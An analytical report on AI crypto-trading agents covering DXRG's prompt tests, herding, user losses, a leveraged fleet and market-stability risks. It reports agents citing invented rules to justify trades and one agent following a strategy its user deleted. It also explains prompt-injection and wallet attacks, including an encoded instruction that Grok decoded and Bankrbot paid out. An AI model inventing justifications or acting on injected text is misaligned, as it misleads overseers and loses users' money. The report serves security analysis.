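DXRG revised the prompt 24 times in the three weeks before launch. To compare versions, its researchers replayed 3,000 recorded situations with the same market data, portfolio and user settings, changing only the prompt. These tests are the best causal evidence in the April paper. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify 4,900 samples of the agents' reasoning. Some of the percentages below therefore depend on Claude's judgment and on whether the agents' stated reasons were their real ones.

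During testing, agents cited rules that did not exist, such as "Hierarchy rule #2", in 57% of their sell decisions. Some of the prompt's wording sounded like law, and the agents treated their own past decisions as precedents. DXRG removed the legalistic wording, told the agents that past decisions were only context, and forbade them to invent thresholds. The share of sell decisions citing invented rules then fell to 3%.

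The agents invented rules more often when trading real money. In their September paper, Barton and colleagues found invented rules in 13.3% of trades early in the event and 6.1% three weeks later. Such rules also appeared in 41% to 54% of decisions to do nothing, with no lasting improvement. The 3% test figure covers only sales, so it is not directly comparable, but a developer who relied on it would have badly underestimated how often the agents invented rules in use. Invented rules also undermine supervision, because a user who reads that an agent sold under "Rule A" has no obvious way of knowing that the rule doesn't exist.

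After DXRG moved the fee sentence to the top of the prompt, as described in the first section, many agents did not trade when prices moved. At the worst point, fees were the main reason in 32.5% of decisions to do nothing. DXRG then put the fee next to the tokens' typical daily price moves of 10% to 50%, and the share fell below 10%.

This "fee paralysis" may not have been a fault. Fees were high and most users later lost money, so an agent that hesitated to trade may have been serving its user well. DXRG judged its prompts by measures that included how often agents traded and how much of their ether they invested, but not profit. A later handout of tokens to participants may also have encouraged trading. MEXC's *DX Terminal Pro Review* (2026) reports that 80% of the weighting for the handout depended on a vault's trading volume, though it misstates the number of tokens in the event.

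Agents also turned loose guidance into strict rules. DXRG had given agents at each activity level a rough minimum share of calls in which to do nothing. The models treated these numbers as targets, and agents at the highest activity level traded in 8.3% of calls, less than those at level 3 (10.7%) or level 4 (12.9%). They also treated "allocate up to 33%" as a target of exactly a third, and some agents kept trading to restore it. Replacing the numbers with comparisons in words put the activity levels in the right order. This is another reason to enforce important limits in code, since a model may follow a number in a prompt too strictly or ignore it.

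The order of information in the prompt mattered just as much. In one test, the DOGPANTS token's market price crashed while the token was being reaped, and agents sent 4,938 sell orders in three hours. Holders were due compensation, but the prompt had described the crash before the payout. After DXRG put the payout first, the share of ether that the affected agents invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0%. The change corrected a misunderstanding, but the higher share does not show that users would have been better off.

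A token's name could affect a purchase. In a separate test of 383 names over 18,560 model calls, DXRG's researchers switched the tokens' names but kept the market data the same. The models chose tokens named after animals more often than others, yet cited market data in their explanations. The names must have caused the difference because nothing else changed, and a person reading the explanations would not have known this.

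### Herding

On March 1, agents for 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour, making 441 purchases in the busiest minute. The agents could not communicate, but every purchase raised the trading volume and recent price gain that other agents saw at their next call, and many of them bought too. Of 908 launch-day buyers, 82 still held their tokens when DXRG checked, and 89% of those 82 were at a loss.

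Agents also sold in crowds. In the largest sell-off, they made 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales. At an even pace, that would take about 70 minutes, during which the harness would call each agent roughly 15 times. All the agents saw the same prices every few minutes, so a single shared reaction would have ended much sooner. The timing better fits a chain reaction, in which each round of sales set off the next.

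Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 sell cascades, which they defined as at least 10 vaults selling the same token within 10 minutes. That number is hard to interpret without a baseline. The agents made about 300,000 trades in 21 days, or roughly 100 every 10 minutes. If half were sales, each of the 12 tokens would have averaged about four sales in that time, and more once fewer tokens were left. Ten sales is only two or three times that rate, so some of the cascades were probably just busy periods. The FEET and POOPCOIN episodes are better evidence of herding.

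The agents did not all trade in the same direction. The paper reports that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents both bought and sold the token in question. It attributes this to differences in settings, strategies and existing holdings, since every agent used the same model. The measure is lenient, because a single purchase among 400 sales is enough to make a period count as two-sided. Meanwhile, the vaults became more alike, with the average overlap between the tokens in two vaults rising from 0.304 to 0.473 on a scale where 1 means identical holdings. The eliminations would have produced some of that increase by leaving fewer tokens to choose from.

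These results are observational. The shared model, prompt and market data could each have contributed, and people who trade memecoins also rush into whatever is rising. Separating these causes would require running the same market again with several models, or with human traders. A small market closed to outsiders is also weak evidence about larger ones, where traders who use other methods can take the opposite side.

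### What the users got back

The median return was 0.492, so a typical vault lost about half its money. Only 16.2% of vaults finished with a profit. Yet users as a group withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited (4,589 of 4,984).

These figures can be reconciled. Only agents could trade in this market, so one vault's losses were other vaults' gains, apart from fees and the ether left in the pools. A minority of vaults probably gained much of what the rest lost. Some large depositors may also have left most of their ether uninvested, which would raise the total without raising the median.

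Users whose instructions specified exit conditions or changes to settings made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who just asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. The September paper gives the same 4.2 as a comparison with the median user, which can't be right because 16.2% of all users made a profit, and 4.2 times that would be 68%. The most successful group's rate was only 41%. That group was the 87 users who used the sliders and the strategy form but never chatted with their agent.

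Barton and colleagues acknowledge that nobody assigned users to these groups at random. People who write precise exit rules may know more about trading or watch their vaults more closely. The 41% comes from about 36 profitable vaults in the best of several groups, so luck probably raised it somewhat. A stronger reason to give precise instructions is that a user can check whether an agent followed "sell if it falls 20%" but can't check whether it tried hard enough to outperform.

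### The successor fleet

In June 2026 DXRG opened a new system in which users created 500 to 599 agents to trade perpetual futures on Hyperliquid. Roughly 100 were active at a time, nearly all of them using a newer model, Qwen3.7-plus. Most had simulated accounts starting at $10,000, and a few traded real money. The September paper covers the period up to August 15.

The fleet lost $217,000 from June 8 to July 26, most of it simulated, calculated with the same fee rate throughout. Without fees, it would still have lost $148,000. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of Hyperliquid's ordinary traders. DXRG drew that sample from the exchange's leaderboard, which may have favoured more successful traders.

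Barton and colleagues say the fleet's biggest defect was that it didn't adjust leverage to volatility. They split the 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how volatile the price was before the purchase.

| | Calmest sixth | Most volatile sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Typical hourly price move | 0.31% | 1.75% |
| Median leverage | 5 | 5 |
| Median position size | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| Positions liquidated | 0.7% | 4.3% |
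| Median return | −0.11% | −0.98% |

The median leverage was also five in the four groups between these. At that leverage, a fall of about 18% triggers liquidation under the Hyperliquid rules in the earlier example. If hourly moves are independent, the typical daily move is about 1.5% in the calmest group and 8.6% in the most volatile. An 18% fall is therefore about 12 typical daily moves in the calmest group but only about two in the most volatile. To face the same risk in the most volatile group as in the calmest, an agent would have had to cut its leverage from five to slightly below one. The agents instead took larger positions in the more volatile markets.

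Agents responded to the risk slider and kept closely to any leverage that a user's strategy named. In effect, they applied their users' settings in all market conditions, and neither the users nor the software adjusted those settings, so the model may not deserve most of the blame. A few lines of code could lower the leverage automatically when volatility rises.

Of the 205 liquidations, 128 (62%) came from agents that followed a momentum strategy, buying what had recently risen, with the trading-frequency slider at its maximum. These agents held only about 11% of the positions, so their liquidation rate was around 18%, compared with a little over 1% for the rest. None of the 411 momentum positions at lower frequency settings were liquidated. Users chose these settings themselves, and those who wanted frequent momentum trades may have wanted more risk in other ways too, so turning down the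 slider might not remove the whole difference. An operator could still refuse this combination of settings, or warn users about it, before any money is at stake.

The best causal evidence in the September paper comes from the agents' prompts, which listed the market's three biggest gainers, three biggest losers and three most traded contracts. Agents bought the third-biggest gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth, although the two were similar in every other measured respect. The cutoff was arbitrary, so being on the list must have made the difference. An operator can therefore steer all its agents towards the same few contracts without meaning to, and a shared list like this could also have contributed to the rush into FEET.

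One agent kept following a strategy its user had deleted. It opened 31 of its 32 positions under the old strategy and was still citing it three weeks later. The paper classes this as a memory problem, because agents kept notes between calls and the old instructions could survive in them. A change of strategy takes effect only if it reaches everything the agent reads.

### Automatic stops

As the first section described, the agents that calculated how far a position was from liquidation chose the same position sizes as those that didn't. Automatic exits look much more promising. Barton and colleagues calculated how the recorded positions would have performed if each had a stop loss at 2% and a profit target at 4%. The average result would have improved by 0.39% of the position's value, with a 95% interval of about 0.21% to 0.57%.

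About 60% of the improvement came from the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation, which the stop would have closed much earlier. The rest came mainly from keeping more of the gains. Of the positions that were up at least 3% at some point within a day, 49% still closed at a loss. A fixed target would have closed many of them at a profit.

This is a calculation on past prices, not a live trial with randomly chosen accounts. In a real crash, a stop can also sell well below its trigger. The stop limited losses from trades that were poor to begin with, but none of the 16 exit rules compared made the fleet profitable.

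Coded protection can also fail. During one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions had no working stop because the system had hit a quota on automatic orders and did not try again. Naja and colleagues' agents had a similar lapse, described in the previous section. Barton and colleagues propose making the position and its stop a single order, so that neither can exist without the other.

### Replaying the same decisions with other models

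In June 2026, DXRG tested whether a better model would have avoided many of these problems by giving 416 recorded situations to Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen3.7. It scored each decision by how far the result fell short of the best available in that situation. The three models' average shortfalls were between 2.633% and 2.644%, and the differences were well within the range of chance.

The similar scores do not show that the models are equally good traders, because when they had to choose a trade in one version of the test, all of them did about as well as random choice. A comparison in which every model performs at chance cannot show which would do better at a task where skill helps. The test also covered only seven days, and stronger models have come out since. The results do suggest that paying for a more capable model would not have helped this fleet in June. Claude Fable 5 cost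 about 25 times as much to run as Qwen3.7-plus.

*When Agents Trade* (2025), a benchmark that ran several agent designs with several models on live markets, also found that the design affected returns more than the model. Luck has a large effect on live returns, so the replay is the more careful test in that respect. DXRG, which builds the software around the model, concludes that reliability comes mainly from that software. Its prompt experiments support this for behavior such as how often an agent trades or cites a made-up rule, but they don't establish it for profit, since neither of its systems found a way to trade profitably.

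The models did differ in consistency. When DXRG repeated the same situation three times, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of contract or direction in 35% of cases, and the two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. The changes made no measurable difference to the results, and more than one trade can fit a loosely worded strategy. But inconsistency makes an agent much harder to test, because a developer who replays a dangerous situation once and sees a sensible trade learns very little about what a Qwen agent would do the next time.

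## Three wallets emptied by error or attack

Agents in the contests and in DX Terminal Pro lost money through trades. In three other incidents between March 2025 and May 2026, agents transferred funds with a combined quoted value of roughly $700,000 to strangers. Two of these agents were not mainly traders, but all three controlled a wallet that could send tokens to any address, as many trading agents do.

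### AIXBT: a break-in through the dashboard

AIXBT is an agent that comments on crypto markets on X. Its makers launched it in late 2024 on Virtuals Protocol, a platform for creating AI agents and issuing tokens tied to them. They also gave it a "simulation wallet" for building model portfolios, though the wallet held real ether.

On March 18, 2025, the crypto bot AIXBT sent about 55 ether, then worth about $100,000, to an attacker. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) quotes the bot's maintainer, who goes by 0rxbt, as calling this a "dashboard access hack" and "not a result of agent manipulation." According to 0rxbt, someone gained access to the dashboard, and the bot made the transfer after two "malicious replies". The team paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved to new keys. Nobody reported getting the ether back.

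The Block was less certain, calling the loss "either a scam or an exploit" and suggesting that the attacker had coaxed the agent through a series of social media posts. The two versions may be partly compatible, because someone with dashboard access could have entered the replies there. But no detailed technical report had come out by then, and 0rxbt had a reason to defend the agent, since the AIXBT token fell more than 21% that day.

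The remedy depends on which version is true. If the agent was responding to a public post, its operators needed to stop it from acting on what strangers wrote. If an intruder used the dashboard, the operators needed a more secure login and a spending limit that nobody could raise from the dashboard.

### Lobstar Wilde: an error of nearly 1,500 times

On February 20, 2026, the developer Nik Pash gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that he wanted it to become a millionaire and told it to make no mistakes. It ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to files, accounts and other tools. The agent had its own X account and could use trading protocols and send tokens to anyone. Pash wrote that developers should shape an agent's personality and motives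 instead of telling it what not to do.

Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR, sent 5% of the supply to the agent's wallet and directed trading fees there. The agent often bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sent it to people who begged for money in replies to its posts.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash, writing as pashpashpash, traces what happened next to a software crash. One of the agent's tool calls contained a name longer than 200 characters. The model's provider did not accept names that long, so it rejected every further request in that conversation. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw normally prompts the agent to save important facts to disk and then summarises the older messages. Both steps need a working call to the model, so neither could run, and Pash had to start a new session. The agent's files survived, including notes on its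 personality and tools, but it had never written down that it already held about 52 million LOBSTAR.

Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent picked up its habit of giving tokens away, but not how many it held. Then a user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance of 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent it all.

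At the quoted price, $300 would have bought about 35,000 tokens, so the transfer was nearly 1,500 times too large. Comparing the balance before and after the purchase would have revealed the error, as would calculating the implied value of the total supply. If $300 bought 5% of the supply, all LOBSTAR tokens together would have been worth $6,000, but the market valued them at almost $9 million.

Pash blames the 200-character limit, which explains how the agent lost track of its holdings but not why it could send all of them in one transfer. A spending cap in code would have stopped the payment whatever the agent had forgotten, and Pash's account does not mention one.

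Accounts of the transfer differ. The agent posted that it had meant to send $4, which doesn't match the $300 purchase. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, attributes the transfer to a misread request. Pash's account, in which the agent understood the request but got the amount wrong, is better evidence because he had the logs.

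Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The attention brought in money because trading in LOBSTAR generated fees for the wallet, which reportedly held more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend. Pash's explanation is specific and plausible, but the public record doesn't show why the transfer happened, only that it did.

### Grok and Bankrbot: one agent instructs another

Bankr lets people trade crypto by posting instructions in ordinary language on X, where its agent, Bankrbot, carries them out. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. One of those accounts belongs to xAI's chatbot Grok. Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, said nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet.

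Grok's wallet had lost money before. On March 7, 2025, a user asked Grok to name a token, and Grok suggested DRB, short for DebtReliefBot (Peaster, 2025, *The Bankr $DRB Surge*). The user launched it through Bankr, which sent a share of the trading fees to Grok's wallet. Later that day, a user manipulated Grok into handing over about 4 ether of those fees, and Bankr responded by making its agent ignore Grok. ForkLog quotes 0xDeployer as saying Grok was "not designed for responsibly managing its own wallet". The wallet took in more than $600,000 in further fees over the following week.

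Bankr later rewrote its agent from scratch and left out the block. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the May 2026 attack. An attacker tagged Grok in a post containing an encoded payment instruction. Grok decoded it and published the result, a plain request for Bankrbot to send 3 billion DRB. Bankrbot treated the request as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens to the attacker. The original post had disappeared by the time CryptoSlate investigated, so its exact wording is uncertain.

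The attacker did not need to steal a key. Grok decoded a message, which is ordinary for a chatbot and would have been harmless if Bankrbot had not accepted Grok's public replies as payment orders. This is prompt injection with an extra step, because Grok rewrote the attacker's text before it reached Bankrbot, the agent that could spend money. A filter that checked posts from strangers would have missed the instruction because it came from the account that was supposed to control the wallet.

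Accounts differ on how the wallet got permission to make such a large transfer. Bankr gave extra abilities to wallets that held a membership token. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker sent this token to Grok's wallet as a gift, while CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found it already there. If BeInCrypto is right, a stranger could expand the agent's abilities by sending it a token. In both accounts, the permission came from the token in the wallet, not from a decision by the wallet's owner.

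The outcome is also in dispute. 0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had come back and that Bankr would discuss the rest with DRB holders. CryptoRank's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain* reports, citing the security firm SlowMist, that 80% to 88% of the funds were recovered and the rest was treated as an unofficial "bug bounty", a reward for finding a flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group of holders, called the case outright theft and said the attacker offered to return 80% only after the community had found out his personal details.

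Bankr restored a stricter block on Grok. It also added optional controls, including limits on which internet addresses can use an account's software keys and a switch that disables orders from replies on X. The address limits would not have stopped this attack, because the order came through X. The switch would have stopped it if turned on, but Grok's wallet had no human administrator to do that, so default settings matter far more than optional ones for an unattended wallet like this.

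### What the tokens would sell for

The headline losses are the number of tokens multiplied by the latest market price. This is a good estimate for 55 ether, which a holder can sell in a large market at close to the quoted price, but a poor one for millions of units of a new memecoin.

| | AIXBT | Lobstar Wilde | Grok and Bankrbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens sent | 55 ether | About 52 million LOBSTAR | 3 billion DRB |
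| Quoted value | About $100,000 | $250,000 to $450,000 | $150,000 to $200,000 |
| Sale proceeds | Probably close to quoted value | About $40,000 | Unclear |
| Returned | None reported | None reported | 80% to 88% |

Estimates of Lobstar Wilde's loss vary widely. Pash put it at about $450,000 and SolanaFloor at $441,000, while ForkLog gave about $250,000, in line with a remark by the agent. The recipient reportedly sold everything within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, or 9% of SolanaFloor's figure.

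This can happen in a simple trading pool that holds LOBSTAR on one side and R dollars' worth of SOL on the other, and sets its price by the ratio between them. Ignoring fees, someone who sells tokens with a quoted value of V receives V ÷ (1 + V/R). If R is $100,000, selling $441,000 worth of tokens brings in about $81,500, and no sale, however large, can bring in more than the $100,000 in the pool. For the same sale to bring in $40,000, the pool would have to hold about $44,000 in SOL. The actual sale may have gone through several pools, so this is an illustration and not an estimate of LOBSTAR's market.

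Pash would have faced the same problem if he had tried to sell the tokens quickly, so $40,000 is a better guide than $450,000 to what he could have raised that afternoon. A slow sale might have earned more, and the tokens' quoted value rose to nearly $550,000 as LOBSTAR's price climbed after the publicity, but strangers had given him the tokens.

The DRB case is harder to judge. The transferred tokens were worth about $174,000 at the quoted price, and the attacker quickly sold them. If the 80% refers to that value, the attacker returned about $140,000 and must have sold at a fairly good rate. If it refers to the sale proceeds, the amount returned could be much smaller.

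Two of these wallets also held far more than any developer had deposited. Pash put $50,000 into one, and strangers then gave it tokens with a quoted value several times that. Grok's wallet collected fees from a token that a user had created. Because anyone can send tokens to a blockchain address, starting an agent with a small deposit does not necessarily limit how much it can lose, and a developer who wants such a limit has to restrict what leaves the wallet.

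### Irreversible transfers and frozen stablecoins

No operator can reverse a blockchain transfer on request, even one made by mistake or under an attacker's influence. CryptoSlate points out that recovery then depends on the other party, public pressure or the police. In the DRB case, it seems to have depended largely on the attacker's fear of exposure. The recipient of the LOBSTAR tokens, who had only asked for money, kept the proceeds from selling them.

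Stablecoins are a partial exception, since Circle, the issuer of USDC, can freeze tokens at a given address. Nobody can freeze ether, which has no issuer, or most memecoins, though some creators keep a freeze function in the token's code. None of the three agents sent USDC, so Circle could not have frozen the funds.

Circle might have been able to freeze some of the funds later in the DRB case. According to CryptoRank, the funds came back in USDC and ether, so the attacker probably held some USDC at one point. But a freeze only helps if it happens before the thief swaps the USDC for something else, which takes minutes. Circle generally acts on legal orders rather than a victim's word, and those orders take much longer. Even after a freeze, the victim still needs a court or the thief's cooperation to get the money back.

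This matters for trading agents because many of them, including those on Hyperliquid, keep their collateral in USDC. An owner who discovers a theft quickly can ask for help, but an agent trading unsupervised overnight can lose its money hours before its owner wakes up. Whether the owner can recover the loss from the developer or the platform is a separate legal question.

### TradeTrap: false news, memories and holdings

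An agent that could trade but not withdraw, like those in DX Terminal Pro, could not have made any of the three transfers. An attacker could still make it trade badly by feeding it false information. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured how much damage this could do.

The researchers replayed US stock prices from October 2025 to two kinds of agent, each starting with $5,000 and able to trade about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq 100. The "adaptive" agent decided for itself which tools to use and when. The "procedural" agent followed fixed stages of analysis, decision and execution. They introduced one attack at a time and kept everything else the same. There were no trading fees, and every order was filled at the recorded price.

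The table shows each agent's return for the month and its maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak to a later low.

| Condition | Adaptive: return | Adaptive: drawdown | Procedural: return | Procedural: drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7.81% | 2.33% | 0.91% | 1.59% |
| Genuine news added | 11.59% | 4.67% | – | – |
| Fake news | 5.26% | 4.92% | 5.83% | 0.99% |
| Altered prompt | 0.89% | 8.12% | 0.57% | 1.83% |
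| False trades in its records | 1.88% | 3.41% | −0.17% | 1.74% |
| False current holdings | 9.83% | 3.12% | −61.02% | 91.97% |

By far the worst result came from software that kept reporting, falsely, that the procedural agent owned a stock. The agent therefore kept selling it. Because the simulation allowed short selling, each sale added to a bet that the stock would fall, but the market rose. The agent's positions averaged about 6.5 times the value of its account, which at one point was down 92% from its peak. A real broker would probably have closed the position much earlier. A limit based on the broker's own record of the account would also have stopped the agent.

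The same attack raised the adaptive agent's return from 7.81% to 9.83%. The software kept wrongly reporting that the agent did not own a particular stock, so the agent kept buying more of it during a month when the price went up. Anyone watching only the account balance would have missed the fault, but the largest share of the agent's money in a single stock rose from 39% to 63%.

Yan and colleagues' figures show that the attacks caused large drawdowns in only one of the two types of agent, although the researchers report them in both. The adaptive agent's drawdown never exceeded 8.12%, and most of the extra risk in the fake-news test came from giving it any news at all. Genuine news doubled its drawdown from 2.33% to 4.67%, and fake news raised it only to 4.92%. Fake news did reduce its return, by more than six percentage points compared with genuine news.

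The paper's claim that the procedural agent resisted fake news is also doubtful. It describes the agent's 5.83% return as close to the result without an attack, but that result was 0.91% or 0.99% in the other tests. The agent was not tested with genuine news, so the effect of the fake stories is unknown.

Yan and colleagues give a single figure for each condition, without a measure of variation between runs. Several differences in the table are smaller than the average gap Wang found between otherwise identical runs, so they could be due to chance. The 61% loss is far too large to be due to chance.

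The attacks also require different kinds of access. Anyone can publish a false story, and an agent that reads the news may see it. Altering an agent's prompt or stored records requires getting into its software, as someone apparently did with AIXBT. TradeTrap calls the altered prompt a "prompt injection", but the researchers edited the instructions directly and did not test whether the agent would obey text from outside. The experiments therefore measure the damage from a successful attack, not how easily an attack would succeed.

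In another test, the adaptive agent made an error closely resembling Lobstar Wilde's. A tool gave it false prices that showed Microsoft and Apple shares falling by about 60%. The agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks and sold everything a day later, when the tool reported a rebound. On the third day, it made no trades because it wrongly counted nine Apple shares as still in its portfolio. The attack had changed prices and news but not the agent's records, so the agent lost track of its holdings without any tampering with those records. Both errors suggest that, before each order, an agent's software should read its holdings from the exchange or blockchain and check the order's size against them in code.

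### What the survey adds

Three incidents are too few to show how often agents lose funds through error or attack. Nobody knows how many agents hold funds without trouble, and these cases became public partly because they involved well-known accounts on X. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that make payments and trades, is the broadest attempt to map the risks. It covers 142 works, including academic papers, technical standards and industry reports, and lists 12 ways a weakness in one part of a system can cause harm in another.

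The attack on Grok and Bankrbot fits what the survey calls "prompt-to-transaction". Mao and colleagues describe three routes by which hostile text can reach an agent with money: news and market data, text stored on a blockchain such as a token's name, and messages from other agents. They also cite an experiment in which an injected instruction copied itself from one agent to the next. Agents with funds are especially attractive targets for injection because the attacker can profit directly, either by receiving a transfer or by holding a token that the agent is induced to buy.

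Lobstar Wilde fits the list less well, since nobody attacked it. The survey does discuss agents that reason correctly but produce the wrong transaction, for example by converting units incorrectly. It also recommends that an agent's stored memories expire and that the agent refresh them before important decisions. Fresh data alone would not have saved Pash's tokens, because the agent did check its balance but misunderstood where the tokens had come from.

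The list of 12 attacks is better evidence of what could go wrong than of what does. Mao and colleagues built it partly by asking whether a failure in one component could harm another. They looked for "direct" support for each attack, meaning a confirmed incident, a working demonstration or an experiment. Five of the 12 have only one such source, and Mao and colleagues mark three as more speculative. Some of the direct support is also weak. For an attack in which agents collude to cheat an escrow system (one that holds a payment until the work is done), the sources are a payment platform's documents and a proposed technical standard. These can reveal a design weakness, but they are not evidence that anyone has exploited it.

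There is much stronger evidence for prompt injection itself, which has no general cure. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026), published three months after the DRB transfer, describes the root causes of prompt injection as still unsolved. Mao and colleagues recommend giving an agent narrow permissions for one task instead of general authority over a wallet. This would limit the damage from injection and from errors like Lobstar Wilde's, since a cap on transfers applies whatever the reason for the transfer.

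A claim of a "$45 million AI agent exploit" also circulates widely. That loss would be more than 60 times the quoted value of the three incidents combined. Until someone traces the claim to a primary source, such as a statement from the victim or the transactions themselves, it is unproven and a poor basis for estimating how much agents have lost.

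## Could many similar agents destabilise a market?

So far, the people who funded the agents have borne most of the losses. To harm other traders as well, many agents would have to sell at once in a market where their sales could move the price.

Similar agents could destabilise a market in four steps. First, agents with similar models and data place similar orders. Second, those orders move the price. Third, the new price appears in every agent's next prompt, where a fall can look like a reason to sell. Fourth, if traders are using leverage, the fall also reduces their collateral, and the exchange starts selling their positions, which pushes the price down further. The sell cascades in DX Terminal Pro fit the first three steps, but the agents there had no leverage.

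### How alike the agents are

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested the first step by giving seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that reflected the gap between the asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left, such as reactions to recent price moves. If these leftovers are independent, they cancel out in a large crowd of agents. If their average correlation is ρ, the variance of the crowd's average is

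(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance for one agent and N is the number of agents. Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment a single model had a variance of 0.021, and no number of models could bring the average below about 0.010. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a more extreme result from a prediction market, where ten AI forecasters were worth only about 1.4 independent ones.

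More capable models were more alike, whether or not they came from the same company. But this finding rests on 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, so it is less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

Using several kinds of model may also provide less variety than it appears to. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, built simulated markets with five agents each from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and changed only the wording of a company announcement. When an announcement of layoffs included explanatory text, the Mistral agents' share of all orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%. Across 30 runs, the agents went from 54 more sales than purchases to 55 more purchases than sales. Rewording an announcement about a share issue also changed which models traded, but the balance of orders barely moved because the changes offset each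 other. These models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may react less to wording. Still, a regulator who counted the models in use would not have known which of them would trade.

### The crashes of May 2010 and October 2025

Automated orders were moving prices, and reacting to them, long before language models existed. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, briefly erasing nearly $1 trillion in market value. Ross and colleagues treat it as a case of algorithms with similar rules acting together. US regulators put more weight on one program that sold stock-index futures at a pace tied to recent trading volume, with no price limit. Other programs traded the contracts back and forth, which raised volume and made the first program sell faster. In both accounts, programs with simple rules reacted to conditions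 that automated trading had helped create.

Leverage played a role in the crypto crash of October 10, 2025. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) reports that about $2.1 billion in positions was liquidated on Hyperliquid in 11 minutes. According to *Autodeleveraging* (2025), liquidations exhausted the insurance funds at several exchanges, which then turned to auto-deleveraging, a last resort in which an exchange closes winning traders' positions when the losing traders can no longer pay them. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts the positions closed this way on Hyperliquid at $2.05 billion, which overlaps with the $2.1 billion above. An agent that had hedged a long position in one coin with a short position in another could have had the short closed and faced the rest of the crash unhedged.

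No evidence links language models to this crash, and Alpha Arena opened eight days later. The trigger was news about tariffs.

In *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, Garcia Seuma (2026) used Hyperliquid's public records to measure how much forced selling in such a crash triggers further forced selling. Each dollar triggered only $0.10 to $0.20 more. If each dollar triggers λ dollars more, an initial sale of V grows to V ÷ (1 − λ), so the chain reaction added between 11% and 25% to the initial forced sales. At λ = 0.9, the total would be ten times the initial sale, and at 1 or above the chain would continue until there were no positions left to liquidate.

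Garcia Seuma attributes the severity of such crashes to the size of the initial shock, the number of leveraged positions exposed to it and the disappearance of buyers. In crashes on Hyperliquid, the cost of trading, measured by how far a standard order would move the price, rose to between 3.2 and 9.1 times its normal level. The exchange's backstop took over 63% of the forced selling in October, which helped keep λ low because those sales never reached the order book. The measurement also covers only one exchange, so it would miss liquidations elsewhere that were triggered by sales on Hyperliquid. The main danger from a fleet of agents may therefore be that they all hold similar leveraged positions when bad news arrives, even if they don't react to each other.

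### How far a fleet could move the price

A rule of thumb from market research gives a sense of scale:

price impact ≈ daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

*The "double" square-root law* (2025) calls this one of the most robust regularities found in markets in 30 years. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024), Sato and Kanazawa tested it on eight years of trading in all liquid Tokyo stocks and found an average exponent of 0.489, very close to the 0.5 of a square root. *A Million Metaorder Analysis of Market Impact on the Bitcoin* (2014) found the same pattern in bitcoin. The full formula includes a multiplier, which averaged 0.84 in Tokyo. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (Bouchaud, 2021) puts it at about 0.5 for US stocks. The estimates below use a multiplier of 1, so they are probably somewhat high.

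The table compares Alpha Arena's total capital of $60,000 with a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 agents. Each agent has $2,000 and uses fivefold leverage, so the fleet holds $100 million in positions. The volumes and volatilities are assumptions too.

| | Liquid market | Thin market |
|---|---|---|
| Daily volume | $20 billion | $500 million |
| Daily volatility | 3% | 8% |
| Impact of selling $60,000 | 0.005% | 0.09% |
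| Impact of selling $100 million | 0.2% | 3.6% |

Alpha Arena was far too small to endanger the bitcoin market. Selling the tournament's entire capital in the liquid market would move a bitcoin price of $108,000 by about $6. Tenfold leverage would raise that to about $18, less than the $43.50 gap between the price in Claude's prompt and the price it paid.

The fleet has a larger effect in the thin market, but only if its agents act together. If each agent independently tossed a coin to decide whether to buy or sell $10,000, their trades would mostly cancel out. The typical imbalance would be about $1 million and the impact 0.36%, a tenth of the figure in the table. A correlation of only 0.1 between any two agents' choices would raise the typical imbalance to about $32 million and the impact to 2%.

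Under the rules in the first section's example, a new position with tenfold leverage is liquidated after a fall of about 7.7%. A fall of 3.6% would not be enough, but it could liquidate older positions already losing money. If buyers withdrew and price impact rose by the factors Garcia Seuma found, the same sale would push the price down by 11% to 33%, enough to liquidate the new positions too. This is only a rough illustration, because the square-root rule describes normal trading.

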